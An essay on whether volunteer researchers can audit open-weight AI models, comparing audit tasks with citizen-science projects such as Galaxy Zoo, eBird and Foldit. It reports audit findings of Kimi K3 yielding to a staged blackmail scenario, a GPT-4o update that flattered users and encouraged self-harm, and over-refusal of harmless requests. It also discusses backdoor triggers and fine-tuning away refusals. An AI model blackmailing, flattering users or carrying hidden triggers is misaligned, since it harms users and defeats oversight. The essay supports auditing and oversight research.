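# Can distributed independent researchers scrutinise open-weight AI models?

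## What open weights let an outsider examine

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, usually without the training data. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi series. A customer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can test it, measure what happens inside it and alter it without asking anybody.

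Open weights make distributed scrutiny possible, at least in principle. Independent researchers (people the developer doesn't employ, pay or give special access) could examine models in parallel on whatever hardware they have, and pool their findings. Whether such a loose community can find dangerous abilities or concealed behaviour, and convince others that the findings are real, depends first on what the download contains.

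### Inside the download

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. Picking one and repeating the process produces text. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. Training sets them, and then they stay fixed. Activations are the temporary numbers that the layers compute, and they differ for every input. Weights are useless on their own, according to the component guide in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), but anyone who also has the code for the model's architecture can run or adapt the model with very little computing.

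Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning would change a whole grid of parameters, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin grids, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin grids are 16 numbers wide, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on smaller hardware, with some loss of fidelity. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This saves computation but not memory, since the hardware still has to hold every expert. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has this design and 2.8 trillion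 parameters.

### What a downloader can do

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) provides the best count of what researchers do with weights. It reviews 242 papers that needed access to weights and 135 that used closed models, and sorts the work into eight kinds of use. Five require the weights. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly require them, because closed developers offer only restricted versions of either. The eighth is prompting, which covers any test that sends inputs and reads outputs, and it was nearly all that researchers did with closed models. The survey covers papers only up to 2024, and most of the open models in them had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so it is better evidence of what weights permit than of what a small team can do with a model the size of Kimi K3.

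Open weights most immediately let an auditor test a model without the developer's filters. Companies often surround a hosted model with separate software that blocks some requests and replies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, treat this as a weakness of open release, since anyone running the model can trivially disable such software. Disabling it also lets an auditor know that a test is measuring the model and not the filter. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, sent harmless requests to Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service and through another company's servers, which ran the published weights with no filter. K3 appeared to refuse 70% of them on Moonshot's service and 4% on the other servers. Moonshot's service had returned an empty reply to most of the harmless prompts, which suggests that the filter blocked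 them, not the model. Agarwal also ran a staged scenario that tempts a model into blackmail, and K3 gave in 4% of the time on Moonshot's service and 22 to 26% of the time on the unfiltered weights. However, the model's step-by-step reasoning was on for Moonshot's service and off for the unfiltered weights, so nobody can tell how much of the difference the filter caused. This is also one person's audit, and Moonshot had not replied to it at publication.

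With open weights, a researcher can record the activations at any layer while the model processes a prompt, compare them across prompts, or overwrite them and see how the answer changes. Miller and colleagues describe a study in which researchers altered individual layers of a network and found that even minor edits to a particular layer could produce unaligned answers about biotechnology and finance.

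Outsiders can also use fine-tuning to find capabilities that a model's refusals hide. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still contain the knowledge needed to carry one out, and a little training against refusal will expose it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on how badly a released model could behave, so evaluators should tamper with it as an attacker would. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

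If the developer has also published the earlier version from which it trained the final model, an outsider can subtract that version's parameters from the final model's. The resulting weight difference contains exactly what the later training changed, which narrows the search considerably. Developers do not always publish the earlier version. For Kimi K2.5, the European Open Source AI Index lists the final weights but found no base-model weights or training code.

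A downloaded copy also stays the same. Developers retire closed models, after which nobody can replicate findings about them, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds that a hosted model can change without notice. Anyone with a local copy can rerun a disputed test a year later on exactly the parameters that produced the original result. This may well be the most valuable freedom open weights give researchers with no institution behind them, because others can check their results instead of taking them on trust.

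All of this assumes that the researcher can run the model. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between a model being available and being accessible, and the largest open-weight models need several data-centre processors. A researcher without them can rent from a hosting company, as Agarwal did, but must then trust someone else's servers again. Researchers may also still need a company's permission to use other tools in their tests. Agarwal used an OpenAI model to grade answers, and OpenAI revoked the account's key for "prohibitive biological use" after it was used to send test questions about dangerous biology.

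### What the weights leave out

Most developers who release a model's final weights publish little of the training data, the training code, or the checkpoints. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) defines checkpoints as copies of the parameters saved at regular steps during training. None of the eight model families that Miller and colleagues surveyed came with open pretraining data. Careful writers therefore call such models "open-weight" and keep "open source" for releases that include much more.

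Ai2, an American research institute, releases its Olmo models with data, code and checkpoints. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues for publishing everything, because outsiders otherwise have to rely on a developer's assurances. Ai2 is promoting its own approach, but its examples are good. Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins checked whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. With weights alone, an outsider could suspect either problem but would struggle to trace its source.

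The lack of training data and checkpoints probably matters most when somebody has hidden a behaviour in the model. An auditor could search the training data for the documents that planted the behaviour and use the checkpoints to work out when it appeared. With only the finished model, the auditor has to infer both. Full openness would still leave a good deal unexplained, since Casper and colleagues count the relationship between a model's training data and its capabilities among the field's unsolved problems.

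### What auditors look for, and who is looking

One of three different things an audit can look for is a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could help cause serious harm, such as assisting with weapons or cyberattacks, whether or not the model normally refuses to use it. A single well-documented success shows that the model has the capability. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because getting a model to show the most it can do (elicitation) takes skill, and a better tester might have succeeded.

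Ordinary bad tendencies are faults that appear at some rate in normal use, such as flattery, false statements under pressure and refusal of harmless requests. Researchers measure them by running many prompts and reporting how often the fault appears. Agarwal's figures for K3 show how much that rate can vary with the test setup.

A hidden behaviour appears only in some contexts, and the model does not reveal it when asked. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately planted to be set off by a particular input, called its trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which gives any single participant more chances to insert a backdoor. Average test scores are nearly useless for detecting one, because a model that misbehaves only on one odd phrase will pass every test that omits the phrase.

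Developers do some of this work themselves. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for malicious tasks before releasing them in 2025, to see how dangerous they could become. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), by the same three researchers, had already noted that Meta released its most advanced open-weight series without a public assessment against its own safety framework. These companies may have run tests and kept the results to themselves, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

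Governments also examine open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and later examined Kimi K3's hacking ability jointly with the UK AI Security Institute. Nonprofits such as METR test open-weight models, and so do companies such as Goodfire, which studied the internals of DeepSeek R1. Academic researchers account for much of the published work that uses weights. Nearly 90% of the papers in Miller and colleagues' sample had a university author. Small teams and individuals do this work too. One group independently evaluated Kimi K2.5, and Agarwal audited K3. Agarwal's stated reason was that the two government institutes had covered K3's capabilities, but nobody had covered how it tended to behave.

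### Many eyes

The hope that outsiders can fill such gaps comes from open-source software. In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people read a program's source code, someone will recognise the cause of almost any fault and someone will see how to fix it. Tse and colleagues apply the idea to model weights. They argue that open release lets outsiders check developers' claims against a model's actual behaviour, and extends oversight to civil society, regulators and downstream developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred experts, makes the more cautious claim that having more people study a model makes the discovery of harmful flaws more likely but does not guarantee it.

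Even for software, public access to the code has a mixed record of exposing flaws. Anyone could read the code of OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, but hardly anybody did, and the Heartbleed flaw sat in it for two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

A deeper objection is that nobody can read a model's parameters as a programmer reads source code. A competent programmer can usually work out what a line of code is for, but a parameter is one unlabelled number among billions, and whatever the model has learned is spread over a great many of them. Researchers have tools for interpreting activations, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that these are not yet common or known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model. Researchers therefore have to run experiments, each of which takes computing time and covers only the inputs that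 someone thought to try.

Repair is harder as well. A programmer who finds a bug can often submit a corrected line for others to check, but a model's bad behaviour has no corresponding line to correct. Tse and colleagues point out that even if the developer retrains the model, the new version helps only the downstream users who adopt it. Attackers can also examine open weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, doubts that the collective-defence argument will keep holding for cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one success and a defender has to cover everything.

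The objection is strong against the idea that volunteers can read a model and spot what is wrong with it, but weaker against a search shared among many people. Finding a backdoor's trigger may take thousands of attempts, but once somebody has found it, anyone with the same weights can test it. When findings are so much easier to check than to make, extra searchers help even if most of them find nothing, provided they do not all try the same things.

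### When scrutiny is meaningful

Scrutiny is meaningful if it finds real problems in time, raises few false alarms, and produces results that someone can act on. The amount of activity alone is a poor measure of this.

A problem is real if others can reproduce it on the same weights and it would matter in use. This standard applies only to problems researchers find, not to claims that a model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A community of volunteers is no better able than a laboratory to declare a model safe.

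Serious hidden behaviours are presumably rare, so even a low false-positive rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 contain a backdoor, and that a detection method catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It will raise about 59 alarms, of which 9 are real. A developer who has investigated the first six and found nothing will probably ignore later ones.

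Researchers who depend on the public download cannot inform the decision to release that model, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. Agarwal's audit followed on 10 August, two weeks after the weights were published. Z.AI gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, but this helps only those partners. Researchers who wait for the public download can still inform whether a hospital or a company adopts the model, whether a hosting site keeps offering it, and what the developer changes in the next version.

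Who can act on an outsider's finding depends on who controls the copies of the model. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, had made it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues record as having more than three million downloads a month. The people who run that model have to hear about a finding before they can act on it, and OpenAI has no list of who they are.

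## How citizen-science projects made volunteer judgements reliable

A hospital or hosting company that hears about a flaw from a stranger has to decide whether to believe the report. Scientists who work with volunteers have long had the same problem. In citizen science, members of the public collect or interpret data, usually unpaid, and the larger projects depend on the judgement of people the scientists will never meet. Some projects ask many people the same question and combine the answers. Galaxy Zoo, which sorts pictures of galaxies, is a well-documented example. Others, such as eBird, which collects sightings of birds, pick out the doubtful reports and have someone more experienced check them.

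### Galaxy Zoo, from clicks to a catalogue

By 2007 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed nearly 900,000 galaxies. Astronomers wanted to know which were spirals and which were ellipticals (smooth and armless), but the software of the time was bad at telling them apart. Kevin Schawinski, a doctoral student at Oxford, had already looked through 50,000 by eye (Fortson, Masters and colleagues, *Galaxy Zoo*, 2011). He and Chris Lintott then put the classification task on a website.

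*Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) describes a website where volunteers classified galaxies. Newcomers read a short tutorial and sorted 15 galaxies that the team had already classified. Anyone who got more than 11 right could begin; the team kept the pass mark low to attract as many people as possible. The site then showed one randomly chosen galaxy at a time, with six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral (such as one seen edge-on), merger, and star or "don't know". About 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications, an average of 38 per galaxy.

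The team first removed 36 users who had repeatedly classified the same few galaxies, perhaps with a script, and kept only each person's first vote on any galaxy. It then tried weighting the votes. All users started with equal weight. The team raised the weight of users who tended to agree with the majority and lowered the weight of those who tended to disagree, then recounted the votes and repeated the adjustment until the weights settled. A galaxy entered the "clean" catalogue if at least 80% of the weighted vote agreed on its type, and the "superclean" catalogue if at least 95% did. Roughly a third of the galaxies made the clean catalogue.

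Volunteers mostly agreed with experts who had classified the same galaxies. Of the galaxies that volunteers called elliptical, one expert catalogue listed the same broad type for 92% of those in the clean catalogue and 99% of those in the superclean catalogue. Volunteers also agreed with another astronomer about which way spiral arms wind in 99.6% of cases, and inspection showed that the astronomer was wrong in all ten disagreements. Agreement was lowest with Schawinski, who had rejected about 15% of the volunteers' clean ellipticals from his own sample. He had used stricter criteria, and the tutorial had not told volunteers to look for faint disks.

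These figures cover only galaxies on which most volunteers agreed, which are presumably the easier ones. *Radio Galaxy Zoo Data Release 1* (2024), from a sister project on radio images, suggests that volunteers are less reliable on the rest. They matched expert verifiers about 85% of the time when their level of consensus was above 0.65, and markedly less often below it. Scientists can therefore use the split of the votes to see which answers to distrust, which they cannot do with a single expert's answer. Experts also often disagree with each other. Fortson and colleagues cite an earlier test in which six leading astronomers classified 830 galaxies on a finer scale and were unanimous on only 1% of them.

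Weighting mattered less than the entry test and the number of votes. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013), the second round of the project, used it only to reduce the influence of volunteers who seemed to be clicking at random. A volunteer's consistency on a question was an average over its possible answers. The answer they chose scored its share of the votes, and each of the others scored one minus its share. If the votes split 70%, 20% and 10%, someone who chose the most popular answer scored 0.8, and someone who chose the least popular scored 0.4. Volunteers who averaged 0.6 or more over all their answers, about 95% of them, kept full weight. Below that the weight fell steeply, to about 0.2 for an average of 0.5. *Galaxy Zoo DESI* (2023) dropped weighting and instead removed 347 of its 38,949 volunteers for labelling most of the galaxies they saw as image faults.

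The project now divides the work between volunteers and a model called Zoobot. *Galaxy Zoo* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671 images from a new survey, and that Zoobot was trained on their answers. For the remaining 30,676 images, Zoobot handled the simplest and volunteers classified the harder ones, so each image needed fewer volunteers.

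### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five volunteers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If five volunteers vote independently and each is right 80% of the time, the probability that at least three are right is 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328, or about 94%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the probability falls to 32%, so the vote is worse than asking one person. Adding voters strengthens both effects. With 25 volunteers, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time in the first case and about 15% of the time in the second. A project therefore has to know that its volunteers are better than chance at the task before it starts counting votes.

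Snapshot Serengeti, in which volunteers name the animals in photographs from automatic cameras, is a good test of the formula. *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016) reports that single classifications were right 88.6% of the time. The most popular answer among 5 to 25 volunteers was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 96.6% for individual experts. But five independent volunteers, each with 88.6% accuracy, should have reached 98.8% together, and 25 should have been almost perfect. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that people find the same photographs hard and confuse the same antelopes.

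For example, suppose volunteers are still right 80% of the time on average, but one image in ten has a misleading feature. Each volunteer is right only 20% of the time on those images and about 87% of the time on the rest. A majority of five is now right 89% of the time instead of 94%, and adding more volunteers can never raise that above 90%. Worse, about 80% of the votes on a misleading image go to the wrong answer, which would be about enough to put the image in Galaxy Zoo's clean catalogue with the wrong label.

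### Errors that everyone shares

Galaxy Zoo had an error of this kind. Spiral galaxies should wind clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often as seen from Earth, but the clean catalogue had 17,100 clockwise spirals and 18,471 anticlockwise ones, a gap far too large to be chance. Either more spirals really did wind anticlockwise, or the volunteers were biased towards that answer.

In *Galaxy Zoo*, Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) tested whether the excess of anticlockwise spirals was real by adding mirror images of some galaxies to the site. A real excess would have switched to clockwise, but volunteers still reported more anticlockwise spirals, which showed that the excess was not real. When the team counted only galaxies that passed the 80% threshold both before and after mirroring, it found 739 spirals of each kind.

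Neither cleaning nor weighting could have caught this bias, because volunteers in general shared it and weighting favours people who agree with each other. Lintott and colleagues had warned that people can agree on a wrong answer. Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, found that requiring more agreement reduced the excess of anticlockwise galaxies but didn't remove it, even among galaxies on which every volunteer agreed. Volunteers almost never disagreed about direction, and the paper traced the excess to an earlier step. When volunteers were unsure whether a faint galaxy had arms at all, they were slightly more likely to see arms that wound anticlockwise, so more anticlockwise galaxies were classed as spirals. When Hayes and colleagues had software choose the spirals without any information about direction, the excess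 vanished, even though humans still judged the direction. Nobody has established whether the cause was human vision or the design of the web page.

Comparing volunteers with experts can also miss errors that both groups make. Distant galaxies look small and dim, so their arms are hard to see and volunteers tend to call them smooth. Willett and colleagues noted that experts and software must have the same bias to some degree, and corrected for it by using nearby galaxies of the same size and brightness as a baseline. Volunteers also often mistook two unrelated galaxies along the same line of sight for a merger, and the published catalogue does not correct this error.

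The mirror test worked because mirroring an image should change the answer in a known way. The test also made volunteers more careful while it was running, so Land and colleagues compared the mirrored images only with unmirrored black-and-white copies that volunteers classified during the same weeks.

### eBird, from filter to reviewer

Galaxy Zoo can show the same picture to 38 people, but a bird sighting usually happens once, with one observer. eBird, run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, therefore checks whether each report is plausible. The Vermont Center for Ecostudies describes eBird's filter as a spreadsheet of the highest count of each species to expect in a county, or group of counties, on a given date. The limit for the varied thrush in Windsor County, Vermont, is always zero, so eBird flags any report of one. According to eBird's help pages, volunteers with local knowledge set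 these limits and update them weekly in some regions.

The app immediately alerts an observer who exceeds a limit and requires comments. It also asks for photographs or sound recordings, Christopher Wood told a Canadian parliamentary committee in testimony published by openparliament.ca. The record then goes into a queue for a regional reviewer. The flow chart in *Overview of the eBird review process* (Viswanathan, 2024) shows that confirmed records go into the public data, while unconfirmed ones are left out and the observer is notified.

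In 2010 the filters flagged about 4% of 18 million observations, and reviewers rejected only 1.5% of the flagged ones. A flag is therefore a reason to check a record, but very weak evidence that it is wrong. The 1.5% doesn't measure errors across the whole database, because the filters miss mistakes that produce plausible records, such as confusing two common sparrows. eBird catches some of these mistakes by letting reviewers and active observers flag photographs and recordings that carry the wrong species name. It has more trouble with birds that nobody reports. Wood said that people immediately think of false positives, but that calling birds are the bigger challenge, presumably because observers fail to notice them.

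This way of checking takes a lot of skilled time, even when each check is quick. By 2018, more than 1,300 volunteer reviewers had spent over 190,000 hours on almost 23 million records, or about 30 seconds per record.

### What the reviews of data quality found

Kosmala and colleagues concluded that volunteers can match professionals if the project is well designed. In the studies they gathered, individual volunteers typically identified species correctly 70 to 95% of the time. Volunteers did better on easy species and improved with practice. Newcomers to Snapshot Serengeti averaged 78.5%, while most people who had classified hundreds of images exceeded 90%. Successful projects combined several methods, such as testing and revising the task before launch, training volunteers, collecting photographs or specimens that an expert could check later, and repeating classifications. Some mixed in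 items with known answers to measure each volunteer's accuracy. Stardust@home, a search for interstellar dust in images from a spacecraft's collector, did this and told volunteers their scores.

They also insist that a fair comparison of volunteers with professionals needs the professionals' error rate too. In one aerial survey, experienced observers recorded only 68% of the moose known to be present. In Project FeederWatch, which counts birds at garden feeders, a filter like eBird's sent 1.3% of observations to experts over three years, so a project can use expert checking without having experts review every observation.

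A less flattering picture comes from Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017), in *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*, who collected 63 ecological and environmental studies that compared volunteers' data with reference data, mostly from professionals. These contained 1,363 separate comparisons. They set three standards, which they themselves call relatively low:

| Standard | Comparisons of this kind | Share that met it |
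|---|---|---|
| No statistically significant difference | 528 | 62% |
| Correlation of at least 0.5 | 81 | 51% |
| Agreement of at least 80% | 525 | 55% |

Even the 62% may be too high, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. Yet 73% of the studies' abstracts described the volunteers' data positively. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues think that researchers picked the usable results out of the poor ones, and that words like "reliable" have no agreed meaning. They recommend deciding how accurate the data must be before collecting any.

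The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Kosmala and colleagues, two of whom had worked on Snapshot Serengeti, describe what good projects achieve. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues report average results across every comparison they could find, mostly from short studies with few participants. In their review, training was associated with about 22 percentage points more agreement. Agreement was 68 points higher among volunteers with a financial or health stake in the result, but the model explained only a fifth of the variation, so that figure is too large to take at face value.

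In *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, Baker, Drury and colleagues (2021) identified 259 schemes and could find out how 142 of them checked their records. Experts checked records in 118 schemes, the community reached a consensus in 24, and software did some of the checking in 14, always alongside another method. Baker and colleagues recommend a layered system, in which software or consensus is used to check most records and experts see only those that are unusual, important or in dispute.

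For the other 117 schemes they found no account of checking. Some of these may check carefully without saying so, but an outsider can't tell. Outsiders would have the same problem with volunteer auditors of AI models who published their findings without their methods.

### Searching for something rare

Voting suits questions that everybody can answer about the same item, but it is unsuitable for finding something that most people will miss. If n people search independently and each has probability p of making a find that others can check, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 people with a 3% chance each, that is about 95%. On average only three of them would find it, so a majority vote would reject the find.

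Unlike a vote, a search can work even when each person's success rate is low, provided that checking is reliable enough to weed out false alarms, which are a serious problem in hunts for backdoors. The formula also assumes that the searchers do not all try the same things. It is little help in interpreting a failed search, because nobody knows p, each searcher's chance of success, beforehand. If p was 0.1%, then 100 searchers had only about a 10% chance of finding anything, and their failure is almost no evidence that there was nothing to find.

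Galaxy Zoo's most famous discovery came from a volunteer who asked about an object that the classification buttons didn't cover. Hanny van Arkel, who worked in the Dutch school system, noticed a smudge beside the galaxy IC 2497. Fortson and colleagues report that she was the first volunteer to ask what it was, though not the first to see it. The survey's measurements already showed that the object was odd, because it was bright in just one of five colour filters, but evidently no one had followed this up. Lintott, Schawinski, van Arkel and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo*, then observed it in visible light, ultraviolet and X-rays, and found a huge cloud of glowing gas with no visible source of energy. They argued that a burst of light from a quasar in IC 2497 was still illuminating the gas, although the quasar itself had since faded. The object is now known as Hanny's Voorwerp, Dutch for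 "Hanny's object".

The "green peas" also began with volunteers, who soon collected more than a hundred small round green dots in a thread on the project's forum. Cardamone, Schawinski and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo Green Peas*, used these examples to work out which combination of colours distinguished the peas from ordinary galaxies and quasars, and found 251 matching objects in the survey's database. The survey's software had labelled 215 of them as stars, but most of those with good enough data turned out to be small galaxies forming stars extremely fast. The volunteers had noticed that the dots belonged together, which allowed the researchers to find the rest by computer.

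The team had not originally planned the forum that made this possible, but set it up because they could not keep up with the volunteers' emails.

### Which audit tasks are votes and which are searches

Grading transcripts is the part of a model audit most like sorting galaxies. Graders decide whether a reply is a refusal, whether the model flattered the user, or whether it gave in to the temptation in a staged scenario like Agarwal's. Many people can judge the same transcript, so the Galaxy Zoo method carries over almost unchanged. An audit can give graders a short entry test, assign several to each transcript, mix in known cases without telling them, and publish the vote splits so that readers can see which verdicts were close.

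The warning about voters who are worse than chance also applies to grading model outputs. If a model gives confident instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure but gets a crucial step wrong, graders without the training to spot the mistake will mostly call the answer correct, and adding more such graders will only make the wrong verdict look more certain. These transcripts should go to specialists, as reports of rare birds go to regional reviewers. Volunteers can still help by first filtering out refusals and obvious nonsense.

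Shared error is probably a greater danger in model audits than in astronomy, because auditors often use an AI model as the grader. Every run of one grading model has the same blind spots, so running it five times does not produce five independent judgements. Different models may also share blind spots if their developers trained them on similar data. Auditors can adapt the mirror test by swapping the order of two answers, removing the name of the model that wrote them, or rewording a reply without changing its meaning, and then checking whether the verdict changes when it shouldn't.

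A report of strange behaviour from a single user is more like a bird sighting, and a project could handle it as eBird does, by asking for more evidence the less plausible the claim is. The auditor has an advantage over the birdwatcher, though: a reviewer with the same weights can rerun the exact prompt and settings, whereas the bird has flown. (Checking that a stranger's computer really ran what its owner says it ran is a separate problem.)

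Volunteers searching for a backdoor's trigger should record what they have tried and pass on any candidate, even if nobody else has seen it work. The group then needs a quick way to test whether the odd behaviour appears reliably with the suspected trigger and disappears without it. A vote on whether the model has a backdoor would be nearly worthless, since almost everyone will have found nothing.

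People who grade thousands of transcripts for refusals may also come across a behaviour that nobody thought to list. In Galaxy Zoo's second version, volunteers answered the question "Is there anything odd?" for every galaxy. An audit could ask graders the same question about every transcript and give them a place to post and compare examples.

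## How volunteer projects divide the work and give credit

Before volunteers can grade transcripts or search for triggers, someone has to divide up the work, and the volunteers need a reason to do it. Volunteer science projects have divided work in several ways. Zooniverse, the platform that grew out of Galaxy Zoo, gives people small, identical tasks. Foldit, a computer game about proteins, sets open-ended puzzles and scores the answers automatically. The Polymath projects put one mathematical problem on a blog and let anyone join the discussion.

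### Zooniverse and the identical task

A research team that wants help from Zooniverse supplies the images or documents, writes the questions, and decides how many answers each item needs. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* gives typical rules for wildlife photographs. The site stops showing a photograph once the first five volunteers have all found it empty, once five have named the same species, or once ten have answered without agreeing.

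Volunteers don't need to know what anyone else is doing, so thousands can work at once. In the first three days of Snapshot Serengeti, volunteers made a million classifications and cleared an 18-month backlog, according to *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*. The University of Minnesota (2026), which helps run Zooniverse, announced in June that more than three million volunteers had made a billion classifications and contributed to over 600 papers.

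The researchers who run a volunteer project set its agenda, and they have to keep recruiting. Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, followed seven Zooniverse projects for their first 180 days. Activity was highest near the launch and then declined, apart from spikes after events such as an article in *Time*. They conclude that crowds are better suited to working through an archive, which isn't urgent, than to constantly monitoring a stream of data. Model audits fall between the two, because the weights stay the same but people deciding whether to adopt a model won't wait long for results.

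Volunteer projects also need paid support. Zooniverse (2025) warned that proposed 50% cuts to NASA and the US National Science Foundation put its work at risk.

### Foldit and the automatic score

Foldit grew out of Rosetta@home, a program that calculated how proteins fold on volunteers' idle computers and showed the process as a screensaver. Its creator recalls in the interview *Protein designer David Baker* that volunteers wrote in to say they could do better than the computer. In Foldit, players reshape a protein on screen, and the software scores it by estimating how stable it is. Staff choose the puzzles, and players compete on a leaderboard, alone or in teams.

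Players of the protein-folding game Foldit correctly predicted the structure of a protein from a monkey virus in 2011, and later designed new proteins from scratch. *Recent advances in de novo protein design* reports that players produced more than ten million models, and that the developers tested 146 of them in the laboratory and found that 56 folded well. The game's score was a cheap way to filter millions of attempts before the slow, expensive laboratory tests.

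This works only if the score rewards the right thing, and *Protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick and Haydon, 2019) describes times when it didn't. The software scored one simple shape, the helical bundle, more favourably than others. Players grew bored of making similar bundles but had to continue to stay on the leaderboard. When the team asked for more complex shapes, even the best-scoring designs failed in the laboratory. The team announced the first of these tests in February 2015 and had no more news for two years. Players eventually noticed a discrepancy in the design tools, and staff realised that the software scored certain shapes wrongly. These shapes are rare in nature, but players often tried them. After a simple correction, good designs arrived faster than the laboratory could test them.

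Foldit had a similar problem when it turned to drug design. *Drugit* (Scott, Smethurst and colleagues, 2025) describes ten weekly puzzles in which players designed small molecules to attach to a particular human protein. The first puzzle's score had no penalty for greasy molecules, so players submitted very greasy ones. The team added a penalty, and the next round's molecules were better. Chemists and software then cut about 6,500 proposals to a shortlist of 19, modifying some along the way. One of the molecules they made attached weakly to the protein, in much the way the player had intended.

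An audit with an automatic score would be just as easy to misdirect. If a project ranked volunteers by how many prompts made a model break its rules, they could score highest by finding one such prompt and submitting hundreds of rewordings. The organisers would need an independent check on what the score rewards and a willingness to change the scoring midway.

### Polymath and the shared proof

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked whether blog readers could solve a problem "that does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", as Scientific American's *Project Polymath* recounts. Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns patterns that must appear in any large enough part of a high-dimensional grid. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, and the aim was a simpler proof.

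Gowers proposed the problem and a first approach. Participants posted half-formed ideas as blog comments and collected the useful ones on a wiki. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted more than 1,000 mathematical comments in seven weeks. By then, Gowers thought the problem was probably solved, though by a different approach from the one he first proposed. Working in public also offered some protection against having an idea stolen because, according to an argument quoted in Inverse's *Dream Teams*, everyone could see where the ideas had come from.

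The project stayed smaller than the mass collaboration Gowers had hoped for. Nielsen counted 23 people credited with notable mathematical contributions on the project's timeline, and Gowers said the number had settled down to "a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Of the fifteen Polymath projects that followed, six led to peer-reviewed papers, and contributors abandoned most of the others early. Newcomers to a discussion like this have to read hundreds of comments before they can add anything useful, which probably limits how many people can join.

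A dozen people who read each other's notes will probably get further in working out why a model misbehaves than a thousand who don't. Once someone has found a strange reply, one person might compare activations while another tests related prompts, and each needs to know what the other has learned.

### How few people do most of the work

Sauermann and Franzoni studied seven projects in which 100,386 users took part. The most active tenth of users made 79% of the classifications on average, and between 71% and 88% in individual projects. The 73% of users who took part on only one day made 15% of the classifications.

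In volunteer projects, a few participants commonly do most of the work. Haklay (2016), in *Why is participation inequality important?*, notes that this inequality has persisted across citizen-science projects for 20 years and can be expected in new ones. Sandin, Baard and colleagues (2024), in *Authorship and Citizen Science*, cite an extreme case in which seven of the 2,433 participants in a project to label old photographs of Copenhagen did about 94% of the work. In Drugit, 333 people loaded at least one puzzle and 160 submitted a new molecule. The number of molecules per person fell by about half for every 17 places down the ranking, which implies that the top 17 players supplied roughly half of the total.

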